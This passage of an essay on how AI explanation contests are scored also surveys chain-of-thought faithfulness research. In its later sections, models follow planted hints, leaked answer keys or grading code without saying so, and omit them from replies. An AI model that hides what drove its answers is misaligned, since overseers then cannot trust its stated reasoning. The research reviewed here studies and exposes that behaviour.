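Tran and colleagues conclude that choosing premises, not deduction, was the main remaining source of error. They base this on the number of questions affected. In Round 1, for instance, ten questions had a right answer with imperfect premises and four had a wrong answer. But an imperfect citation usually cost much less than a wrong answer. The scores show how many points CoTu lost to each on Task 1, and the fully correct questions show what it would have scored under the 2025 selection rule:

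| Round | Lost to wrong answers | Lost to premises | Task 1 score in 2026 | Score under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.00 | 1.76 | 21.24 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
| Round 2 | 1.50 | 0.40 | 23.10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Final | 0.50 | 0.26 | 5.24 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

(The 5.24 in the last row is CoTu's automated score in the final, 10.24 of 11, minus five points for the physics questions, all of which it answered correctly.)

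CoTu lost more points to wrong answers than to imperfect premise citations in every round, and almost four times as many in Round 2. Under the 2025 rule, each imperfect citation would have lost a full point, so premise selection would have been the bigger problem in Round 1 and the final. Whether CoTu should work on its citations or its translations next therefore depends on which edition's rules it expects to compete under.

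The choice of rule also changes how much progress there seems to have been. Between Rounds 1 and 2, CoTu's Task 1 score rose by 9% under the 2026 rule and would have risen by 82% under the 2025 one. F1 gave the ten imperfect citations on right answers in Round 1 an average of at least 0.64, while exact match would have given them nothing. (In the final, the strict rule would leave only two of six questions with any credit, which is far too few to compare teams on.)

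CoTu's premise errors may also have occurred because its language model listed the supporting premises in a separate step, after Z3 had given the verdict. The list could therefore include premises Z3 didn't need, or leave out ones it did. Tran and colleagues plan to tie the citations more closely to the formulas. The removal method that Kartáč and colleagues used at SemEval would do that, although it can still miss the gold set if there is more than one proof.

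### The best system came third

For the 2026 final, the organisers fixed the imbalance in the 2025 formula. Systems could earn up to 11 points by answering six questions on university rules and five physics problems. Experts gave up to 4 more points for the depth of the structured reasoning, such as logical translations, proofs and written steps. Together these made up a technical score out of 15, and the presentation counted for another 15.

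| | Maximum | CoTu |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and premises, marked automatically | 11 | 10.24 |
| Depth of reasoning, marked by experts | 4 | 3.20 |
| Technical score | 15 | 13.44 |
| Presentation | 15 | 8.80 |
| Total | 30 | 22.24 |

CoTu had the highest technical score of any team (the next best was 12.51) but finished third overall. It received 90% of the technical marks and only 59% of the presentation marks.

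Tran and colleagues' paper doesn't include the other teams' full results, but these figures set a lower limit on the presentation scores of the two teams ahead of CoTu. No other team had more than 12.51 technical points, so each of the two needed at least 9.73 presentation points to reach 22.24. That is about one point more than CoTu received, a small difference on a 15-point scale but enough to offset CoTu's having the highest technical score in the contest.

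The weights printed in 2025 gave five-sixths of the marks to the system and one-sixth to the presentation. CoTu would have been much harder to beat under those weights. Each technical point would have counted five times as much as a presentation point, so the runner-up on technical score, 0.93 points behind CoTu, would have needed 13.45 out of 15 from the judges to draw level. The two teams ahead of CoTu may have got that much.

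The weights in the two finals differ in other ways too. This is how much of the maximum score each part could contribute:

| | 2025, as printed | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 42% | 27% |
| Premises | 25% | 10% |
| Written explanation (2025) or depth of reasoning (2026) | 17% | 13% |
| Presentation and questions | 17% | 50% |

Under the 2025 gate, a team also could not earn any marks in the first three rows for an item unless it had both the right answer and the right premises. In 2026, a team whose system got everything wrong could have earned the full 50% for its presentation, though judges might not have given such a team high marks.

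A contest can reasonably decide that explaining a design to experts is worth as much as building the best system, especially if many of the entrants are students. The result is then a ranking of teams rather than systems. The technical scores are a better guide to which system answers and justifies questions most reliably, although in the final they rest on only 11 questions. CoTu placed fourth and sixth in the two selection rounds, which had 50 questions each.

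### The explanations that nobody graded

The 2026 organisers announced a criterion that is missing from the published scores. An early version of the call, URA's *The 2nd Challenge*, defined P2 as the relevance of the premises and P3 as the flow of the reasoning, and it required every team to use a logic engine. By the time registration opened, the engine was optional, P2 was the quality of the explanation (clear and coherent prose that justifies the answer), and P3 was the depth of the reasoning. A co-organiser repeated these definitions in a call for participants on 4 May 2026, the day of the kick-off workshop. That call also lists two automated phases and a live final (Di Nardo (2026), in *[IJCNN Competition] CfP for EXACT 2026*).

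CoTu's P2 score was premise F1, the measure that the early version had described. Premise F1 is quite different from a measure of how good the explanation is. Suppose a system answers the question about the missing research paper with "yes", cites Premises 2 and 4, and explains, "The student did well in the exam, so the rules apply." Its premise F1 is 1, but the explanation is nonsense. Another system might explain clearly that Premise 4 rules out a pass whatever happens in the exam, cite only that premise, and get 0.67.

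The official page also said that a committee would review the explanations in the selection rounds. Any such review added no points. CoTu's totals of 49.02 in Round 1 and 52.20 in Round 2 are exactly the sums of its answer score, premise score and time bonus. Every answer had to come with an explanation, but judging by these totals, a system could have qualified for the final with the same sentence attached to every answer. For physics problems, which have no gold premises, the selection rounds graded only the number and its unit.

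The final included a human grade for reasoning, but Tran and colleagues describe it as a grade for depth, based on formal translations, proofs and written steps. URA Research Group had advised teams that richer evidence of this kind would help them. A long logical derivation can be deep and sound but no use to a student who wants to know whether they can still pass. No part of the published 2026 score measured whether an explanation was clear to people. The 2025 judges had graded this, though only on five questions and for a sixth of the marks.

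The presentation's share of the score was also a surprise. The official page said that the final score would combine P1, P2 and P3, with weights to be announced when the data came out. It said that finalists would present their approach, but listed no separate score for the presentation, and that teams with stronger reasoning would rank higher. The organisers may well have explained the new rules at the workshop, but anyone who read only the announcement would have expected a contest about the quality of explanations, won by the team with the highest technical score.

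## What can an expert panel judge, and how far can its scores be trusted?

An expert panel at a contest may grade the explanations a system writes, or it may grade the team that built the system as it defends its work. EXACT's final included both kinds of grading, and CoTu lost because of the presentation. Whether that result was fair depends on what a defence can show and how much the marks would have changed with different judges.

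### What a live defence can reveal

Judges can seldom learn from a system's output why the team built it as they did, what they tried first, or where they know it fails, but judges can ask the team. For example, a judge who asked CoTu how its system chose its citations would have learned that the citations didn't come from the logic solver's proof. Even a perfect premise score can't show this. Judges can also ask whether the training data contained questions like the test questions, or what the system does when two premises contradict each other.

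The panel has to take most of the answers on trust, since judges can't check much code in a short session. A defence also can't establish that the system's explanations are sound on questions nobody has seen. If one in five explanations is unsound, a demonstration on five random questions will include no unsound explanation about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). If the team picks the questions, the judges learn almost nothing about the rate. If the system goes wrong on one question in twenty, the judges would need 59 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To find out how often explanations are sound, someone has to grade a large sample of them.

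### Grading written explanations

The Open Proof Corpus is a good example of careful expert grading. Over four weeks, Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. Each judge saw the problem, a reference solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and wrote a justification. Judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise or found the proof too convoluted. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs.

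Before the main round, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with two judges for roughly a third of them. The organisers used the disagreements to clarify the instructions, especially on how much a correct proof may leave out. Over the whole project, a second judge graded about 10% of proofs.

Judges agreed on 90.4% of the double-graded proofs. Since 43% of all proofs passed, two judges passing proofs at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time, so the observed agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.80. That is much higher than the kappa of 0.43 for physicists and models locating the first false step in a solution, though a single verdict on a whole proof is also easier to agree on.

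Dekoninck and colleagues also estimate how often one judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

- 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², so *p* is about 5%

This is probably too low. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error subtle enough to escape one judge is more likely to escape the other, in which case both agree on the wrong verdict. The judges' mistakes also mostly consist of passing flawed proofs. If all of them do, the same figures imply that a judge passes about 8% of flawed proofs and fails no sound ones. This bias helps models whose errors are hard to spot.

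After grading several hundred proofs, the judges began to receive a list of possible problems with each new proof. The model o4-mini wrote these lists, which did not include a verdict. The judges said the lists helped them find errors. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, so the lists don't seem to have biased them towards the model's opinion. But reading the same list still makes two judges less independent of each other.

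A correct-or-incorrect verdict suits proofs. In many fields an answer can be partly right or poorly explained, and judges need a scale. Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, tested eleven models on life cycle assessment, the practice of estimating a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. Seventeen practitioners, who reported at least five years' experience, wrote 168 reviews without knowing which model had produced each response. They rated scientific accuracy and quality of explanation separately, from 1 (poor) to 4 (expert). These are six of the eleven models:

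| Model | Accuracy | Explanation | Standard error of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.75 | 3.17 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.81 | 2.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.75 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.11 | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 0.24 |

(The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average.)

The separate ratings were useful because they showed a contrast that a single overall grade would have hidden. Gemma 3 had the lowest accuracy of all eleven models, and reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in more than half of its responses, yet its explanations were rated almost as high as GPT-4.1's.

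The explanation ratings are nearly useless for ranking the models, though. Nine of the eleven averages lie within 0.26 points of each other, and their standard errors range from 0.16 to 0.35. Llama 4 Scout is 0.41 points ahead of GPT-4.1, but that is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and one model would come out on top by chance even if all were equally good. DeepSeek-R1 came last, but the survey page ran its preliminary reasoning straight into its answer. This confused the reviewers, and Donaldson and colleagues think it caused the low score.

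Only a few responses got more than one review, so Donaldson and colleagues could not measure agreement between reviewers. They used the standard error instead, but it also rises when a model does well on some tasks and badly on others.

### Two contests that judged explanations

*Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 contest on job interviews run by the machine learning organisation ChaLearn. Systems took 15-second clips of people talking to a camera and predicted how strongly crowd workers would favour inviting each person to an interview. In a second stage, the systems had to explain the recommendation in words. Experts in psychology, recruitment and machine learning graded the explanations for a small sample of clips. For each clip, they rated how clear and sound the explanation was and how well it explained the decision. They then gave overall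 ratings for creativity and for how well the explanations helped them understand the model.

Of 72 registered participants, only two teams finished both stages:

| Criterion (0–5) | BU-NKU | TUD |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Explains the decision | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Helps to understand the model | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Average | 3.56 | 3.16 |

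The organisers declared a tie. Leaving out creativity would have widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.68, and it is hard to see why a recruiter would want a creative explanation.

The oddest result is that the judges rated BU-NKU's explanations much higher than TUD's for understanding the model. TUD predicted with simple linear formulas, and its explanations reported which measurements counted most in them. BU-NKU made its interview prediction with a more complicated model, then fitted a small decision tree to the predicted personality scores and turned the tree's path into a few sentences. Those sentences described the tree, not the model behind the prediction. TUD's reports were long lists of measurements and percentiles, which probably put the judges off. The judges also rated the teams' explanations about equally sound, although BU-NKU's predictions were the best in the contest and TUD's were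 barely better than predicting the average for everyone.

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge of 2018 used judges differently. According to Data Science Central, the credit-scoring company FICO ran it with Google and researchers from several universities. Teams predicted whether applicants for a home equity credit line would repay, and explained their models. FICO announced that the winner scored highest on a test of how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long the explanations took to go through.

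*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the test from the perspective of IBM, the winning team. The data scientists read the explanations and tried to predict the model's output. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their time for 30%. IBM's entry had two rules with three conditions each, which anyone could apply quickly. It was right about 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best models.

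Testing what judges can do with an explanation has a big advantage over asking what they think of it, because an eloquent but empty explanation won't help them predict anything. But this test rewards simplicity most. A model that rejects everyone, with the explanation "this model rejects everyone", would get full marks for accuracy and speed, so the organisers would also need a minimum standard for the model itself. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) raised a similar objection to the only judging task FICO had released at the time, in which data scientists had to use the explanations to predict test cases. An uninterpretable algorithm could do well just by predicting accurately.

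A team from Duke University didn't think the contest needed black boxes (models too complicated for people to follow). *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the Duke entry, explains that each of the 23 pieces of data about an applicant already had a clear meaning, and that most methods are about equally accurate on data like that. In Rudin and Radin's account of the contest, summarised in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the goal was to build a black box and explain it, and one team, Duke's, broke the rules by submitting a fully interpretable model. IBM's two rules were directly interpretable too, so Duke was less of an exception than the account suggests.

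Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models for such decisions instead. This matters for judging because a separate explanation of a black box can be wrong about it. The Duke entrants complained that the contest's judges could not test whether an explanation matched its model, could not use the teams' interactive tools, and saw partial explanations for only four applicants. Someone guessing between "good" and "bad" risks would get all four right one time in sixteen. Arya and colleagues add that FICO never disclosed the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how close the contest was.

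### How large is the error in a panel's score?

Suppose three judges rate a presentation 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. The average is 4 and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 1.

- Standard error of the average = standard deviation / √(number of judges) = 1 / √3 = 0.58

Another panel of three from the same pool could easily give an average half a point higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval from these three ratings would run from about 1.5 to above the top of the scale.

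The gaps that decide ranks are often smaller than that. ChaLearn's finalists were 0.40 points apart. In EXACT's final, a presentation lead of 0.93 out of 15 (about 0.31 on a five-point scale) was enough to overtake CoTu. If judges' errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about 50 judges for a gap of 0.40 to be twice its standard error.

That is somewhat too pessimistic when the same judges rate every team, because a strict judge lowers everyone's marks. Consider two ways in which Team A could beat Team B by a point:

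| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Team B, if judges differ only in strictness | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Team B, if judges disagree about the teams | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the middle row, all three judges score Team A exactly one point higher. In the bottom row, Judge 1 prefers Team B, and the average gap of one point has a standard error of 1. Both rows have the same averages, so readers can't tell them apart unless the organisers publish each judge's marks.

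Adding judges reduces chance error slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many judges. It doesn't reduce errors that the judges share. If most people in the pool of potential judges prefer confident speakers, a panel of 50 will too.

### Judging people who speak on camera

ChaLearn's data offers some evidence on this, because its labels were people's judgements of speakers. About 2,500 crowd workers compared pairs of clips and chose which speaker seemed more friendly, organised and so on, and which they would rather interview. Escalante and colleagues then had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs and measured their disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if everyone makes the same choice and 1 if the choices are evenly spread. Average entropy ranged from 0.72 for "organised", the trait with the most agreement, to 0.85 for "imaginative", the one with the least. An 80–20 split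 between two options would give 0.72, though the comparison is rough because the raters could also choose "don't know". The raters agreed more than chance would predict, but a panel of three such raters would often split.

The speakers' delivery predicted the interview ratings much better than their words did. Compared with guessing the average rating for everyone, a model that used the picture and sound reduced the error by 29%, while the better of two models that used only the transcripts reduced it by 4%. A current text model would surely get more from a transcript than the crude ones of 2017, but a gap that large suggests that appearance and voice mattered a lot.

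The ratings also show signs of a halo effect, in which one general impression influences every separate rating. Ratings on the five personality traits together accounted for 91% of the variation in the interview ratings. A halo effect would produce that result, but so would raters who sensibly based their interview ratings on the traits. In a contest, marks for "clarity" and "depth" may both reflect the same general impression.

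The raters were partly influenced by speakers' gender, race and age, which had nothing to do with merit. Women had a 56% chance of an above-average interview rating, compared with 49.5% for men. White speakers had a 54% chance, compared with 44% for African-American speakers. Women's chances peaked at ages 19 to 24, whereas men's rose with age. The correlations were weak, at about 0.07, and the raters had only 15 seconds of information. Professors who question a team about its design have far more relevant information, so I would expect smaller effects there, but averaging three professors' scores can't remove a bias they share.

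### Getting more from the same judges

Blinding is easy for written explanations, and both the Open Proof Corpus and the life-cycle benchmark hid the models' names from graders. It is much harder in a live defence, but organisers can still withhold the teams' affiliations and automated scores, and they can have other judges grade an anonymous transcript. If the transcript and live marks differ a lot, delivery is probably influencing the result.

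Asking every team the same core questions makes the marks easier to compare. Judges can also use part of the session to test the system itself. Dunietz and colleagues suggest that a suspicious evaluator should ask for the same fact in several ways. They tried a version of this with 201 multiple-choice questions about two short stories, where the questions in each group covered the same information in different words. XLNet got 37% of single questions right but only 20% of the groups entirely right. Two educated people got 96% of single questions and 93% of the groups right. A judge who rewords one question during a defence can expose a lucky answer in a minute or so, though a few such questions won't show how often the system fails.

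Dunietz and colleagues also recommend comparing two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone. People tend to fill in missing steps as they read, but they can spot a gap more easily when they also see a more complete answer. This would help expose the omissions that human and model graders often miss.

The choice of judges matters as well. As Arya and colleagues point out, a rejected loan applicant wants to know how to get a different decision, while a regulator wants to know whether the whole system obeys the law. Data scientists, FICO's judges, are neither. The best evidence comes from intended users doing their real work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) tested explanations on analysts who review transactions for fraud:

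| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions (%) | Extra time compared with score only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction and model's fraud score | 82.2 | – |
| The same, plus a LIME explanation | 83.2 | 12 |
| The same, plus a TreeSHAP explanation | 81.9 | 31 |
| The same, plus a random explanation | 82.7 | 10 |

LIME and TreeSHAP are standard methods for showing which features of a case affected a prediction. Neither clearly improved the analysts' decisions, and a random explanation did about as well. A panel of machine learning experts could have rated the real explanations highly without discovering this. Users can't judge everything either. A student can say whether an explanation of the resit rules is clear, but may not notice that it leaves out a rule.

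Publishing how closely judges agree lets readers decide how much weight to give the marks, though it doesn't improve the marks themselves. Dekoninck and colleagues needed a second judge for only a tenth of the work to report agreement. In a final with a few teams, organisers can publish every judge's marks.

### Replacing the panel with a formula

The organisers of GearXAI, a contest at the 2026 IJCAI-ECAI conference in Bremen, chose to rank explanations without judges. Systems had to use vibration readings to classify a gearbox as healthy or as having one of eight kinds of fault. With each diagnosis, they also had to return a relevance map, a set of numbers showing how much each reading mattered.

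Accuracy was only an entry requirement. A system needed a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the nine classes) of at least 80% on hidden test data. Systems that passed were then ranked by this score alone:

- Explainability score = 0.4 × faithfulness + 0.4 × mechanistic relevance + 0.2 × simplicity

A program measures faithfulness by deleting or inserting the readings that the map marks as important and checking how the diagnosis changes. Mechanistic relevance means that the map makes physical sense for a gearbox, and simplicity means that it is compact. The organisers also promise on the contest's website to reward maps that stay stable when the input changes slightly, but the published weights don't include a separate one for stability.

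This requirement is much less strict than the one in the 2025 XAI Challenge, where every item needed an exactly right answer and citation. A GearXAI entry has to pass only once, and accuracy above 80% adds nothing to its score. A system with 81% accuracy and slightly better maps would therefore beat one with 99% accuracy, which is a strange result if a factory wants to use the winner.

The formula gives the same entry the same score every time, and a persuasive presentation can't change it. But the score still depends on the organisers' judgement, because they chose the weights and defined what makes physical sense. Suppose one system scores 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.9 for each of the other two parts, and another scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.6 for the others. The totals are 0.78 and 0.72, so the system whose maps reflect its own diagnoses less faithfully wins. Teams also know the formula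 in advance and can train their systems to score well on it, whereas they can't prepare for every question a professor might ask.

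## Does a well-graded explanation show how the system reached its answer?

GearXAI's program tests faithfulness by changing the input, because nobody can judge faithfulness from an explanation alone. Suppose two systems are asked whether 2,346 is divisible by 3, and both answer, "Yes. The digits add up to 15, which is divisible by 3."

Suppose two systems are asked whether a number is divisible by 3, and both say yes and explain that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. System A adds up the digits. System B answers yes whenever a number ends in 3, 6 or 9, then writes the kind of explanation that usually follows a yes. A grader who sees only the text has to give both the same mark, because the argument is equally sound and convincing, even though it describes only how System A reached its answer.

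A second question can tell them apart. The digits of 2,356 add up to 16, so System A answers no, while System B still answers yes. This question wouldn't catch a System C that divides by 3 and then explains its answer with digit sums, because System C gets every number right. Researchers would have to interfere with its internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers.

### Deleting what the system cites

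DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made from seven datasets, proposed two measures for systems that cite part of a text. Both start from the probability that the model gives its answer when it sees the full text:

- Comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the cited parts
- Sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the cited parts

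A faithful citation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a sufficiency near 0.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is positive, and it cites the word "superb". Without that word its confidence drops to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only that word it is 85% sure, so sufficiency is 0.05. If it had cited "charming" instead, and deleting "charming" left it 88% sure, comprehensiveness would be 0.02. A reader might find both citations equally convincing. (The fact-removal score used on HotpotQA counts only changed answers, so it would miss a drop from 90% to 60%.)

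On real film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in three ways for the same model and averaged the two measures over citations of different lengths:

| Ranking of words | Agreement with people's highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights inside the network) | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

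The words ranked highest by attention best matched people's choices, but deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence more. A benchmark that scored only agreement with a gold set would have given the less faithful ranking a higher score.

Low comprehensiveness doesn't prove that a citation is unfaithful. If the review also called the film "wonderful", the model's confidence could stay high after "superb" was deleted. Deleting words can also lower confidence just because the remaining text is odd.

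One design avoids the need for these tests by having one model select sentences and a second model answer from only those sentences. DeYoung and colleagues consider such pipelines inherently faithful. One of them classified film reviews well (F1 of 0.86), but its selections overlapped little with people's highlights (F1 of 0.145). A faithful citation can therefore get a very low premise score. The design also guarantees only what the second model read, not how it got from there to the answer.

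For a written reasoning chain, the equivalent test is to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues truncated and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models and inserted mistakes into it. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others. Some computation also does not appear in the text. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another.

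### Planting a hint

A different test adds something to the input that ought to be irrelevant:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the explanation acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they found that suggested answers and similar biases in the prompt systematically changed models' answers, but the models' reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer,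 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young repeated the test in 2026 on twelve open models, always with hints towards a wrong answer. The models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that had changed their answers, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged using a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but mentioned an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5% of the time. In about a tenth of all runs with a written hint, the model changed its answer without acknowledging the hint.

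These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and also a keyword search backed up by a panel of three models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge and 94.8% with the keyword search and panel, compared with Anthropic's 39%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the twelve models with Claude as the judge and first with the keyword search and panel.

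In 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, acknowledged using hints to answer questions. Its post, *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, responds to Anthropic's statements that such tests no longer worked because recent models seldom used the hints. All thirty models still followed some incorrect hints. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed them most, and they rarely acknowledged it. However, OpenAI, Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic release only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out acknowledgements.

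Redwood also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. On the same transcripts, an older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a result close to Anthropic's, while Claude Opus 4.8 rated the reasoning as far more faithful. In one transcript, R1 answered a question about whether doctors should let a competent patient refuse insulin. Most of its reasoning favoured letting her refuse, but it chose a court-appointed guardian, which was the answer in leaked grading code. Both judges identified R1's mention of the code, but only Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had relied on it.

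All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the researchers could give a correct hint only on questions the model had first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second try without help. Leaving out those questions reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is the most relevant result for benchmarks, because it means a system that uses a leaked answer is less likely to acknowledge it when the answer is correct and earns marks.

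Counting changed answers can also miss much of a hint's influence. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) attributed hints to a professor, a friend or a dog. In the three families of open models they tested, a hint shifted the log-odds of the suggested answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other answers) by a roughly constant amount on average. A shift of 2 would raise an answer's probability from 20% to 65%, often enough to change the model's choice. The same shift would raise a probability of 2% to only 13%, which would rarely change the choice, so the count would usually miss it. This would also explain why nearly all of Redwood's models followed incorrect hints more often on the harder of its two question sets, where they were presumably less sure of their own answers.

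Hints can also come from documents that a system looks up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models clues about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this less often when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Out of all answers given with a clue, models also followed the preference without stating that decision more often when the clue came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second difference by at most 7 points.

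A contest judge often sees only the final reply, so may not benefit from reasoning that acknowledges a hint. In Young's tests, a keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. The acknowledgement would also be missing if the reply just summarised the case for the chosen option.

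### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a neural network, but what it includes may still be accurate. They replaced reasoning that had failed a hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

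Zaman and Srivastava also sampled several explanations for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 samples, the rate for Gemma 3 4B reached almost 90% for hints from a professor, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But a model that mentions the hint in only one explanation out of eight would reach 88% with 16 samples (1 − (7/8)¹⁶). A user normally gets one explanation, which in that case would omit the hint seven times out of eight. For hints in the question's metadata, extra samples made little difference.

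The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests that models leave out the hint because statements in a reasoning chain usually help the model reach the answer, and mentioning the hint may not. In this account, the hint nudges the reasoning in a certain direction, so the text isn't purely an excuse invented afterwards. That fits Redwood's result for correct hints, since a model nudged towards the right answer can often find a real argument for it.

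The objection refutes the claim that such reasoning is mere decoration. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the answer changed, because the explanation leaves out the hint that changed it.

Models' explanations can also be unfaithful without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that answered yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% for some production models, but was only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A grader who saw only one of the two answers could find its argument convincing.

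### Answer first or reasoning first

Language models write from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have influenced it. An explanation that comes first can. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested the difference on choices about affordable housing, with 360 choices per model in each format. This is how often the choice differed from the one that the model made when asked for no explanation:

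| Model | Choice first (%) | Explanation first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 29.7 |

Writing the explanation first clearly affected Gemma's and Qwen's choices. Most of the change in Phi's choices appeared even when the choice came first, so the different format or chance probably caused it.

Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, ran a similar test on two small models that answer questions about images. They treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness because, they argue, order should hardly matter if the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. This seems backwards, because if a model uses its written reasoning to work out the answer, removing it should change some answers.

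Agreement can also come from a fixed bias. On one task, the LLaVA model gave the same answer 98.7% of the time whether it explained or answered first, but it was right only 0.8% of the time because it nearly always chose the first of two images. When the first image was correct, the other model, Qwen-VL, chose it 71.5% of the time with the explanation first and 42.5% with the answer first. When the second image was correct, it chose that one 55.5% and 82.5% of the time, respectively. Its average accuracy over both tasks was almost the same in either order (63.5% and 62.5%), so order mainly changed which image it chose more often.

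Organizers who want explanations to have a chance of affecting answers should ask for the explanations first, although Liang and colleagues found that this order produces more outputs that a program can't read. Even then, the explanation may not be faithful. In the hint tests, the reasoning also came before the final answer, and much of it left out the hint.

### Does a solver escape the problem?

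Some systems, including CoTu's, translate the question into a program or logical formulas, which a separate tool then solves. Young describes an early example, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, as faithful by construction, though it works only for questions that a model can translate into symbols. The program produces the answer, so a reader who sees the program knows how the last stage worked.

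The stages before and after the solver have no such guarantee. Suppose a library lends laptops to members who are over 18 and owe no fines. Amir is 19 and owes nothing. A language model translates the rule into a formula but omits the condition about fines, and the solver correctly derives from that formula that Amir may borrow a laptop. The language model then writes, "Amir is over 18 and owes no fines, so he may borrow one."

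The explanation is sound, the answer is right, and a citation of the rule and both facts would match the gold set. But the system never checked Amir's fines, so it would still say he could borrow a laptop if he owed £10.

Generating the explanation directly from the proof would fix the last stage. The text would then be "Amir is over 18, so he may borrow one", and a reader could spot the missing condition. The translation would remain a problem, because the formulas don't show why the model chose them. If a hint made the model favour "yes", it could write formulas that lead to "yes". The solver would then correctly derive "yes", and the hint would not appear in the proof. Researchers can test for this by adding hints to the question and checking whether the formulas change.

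### Grading the explanation as an argument

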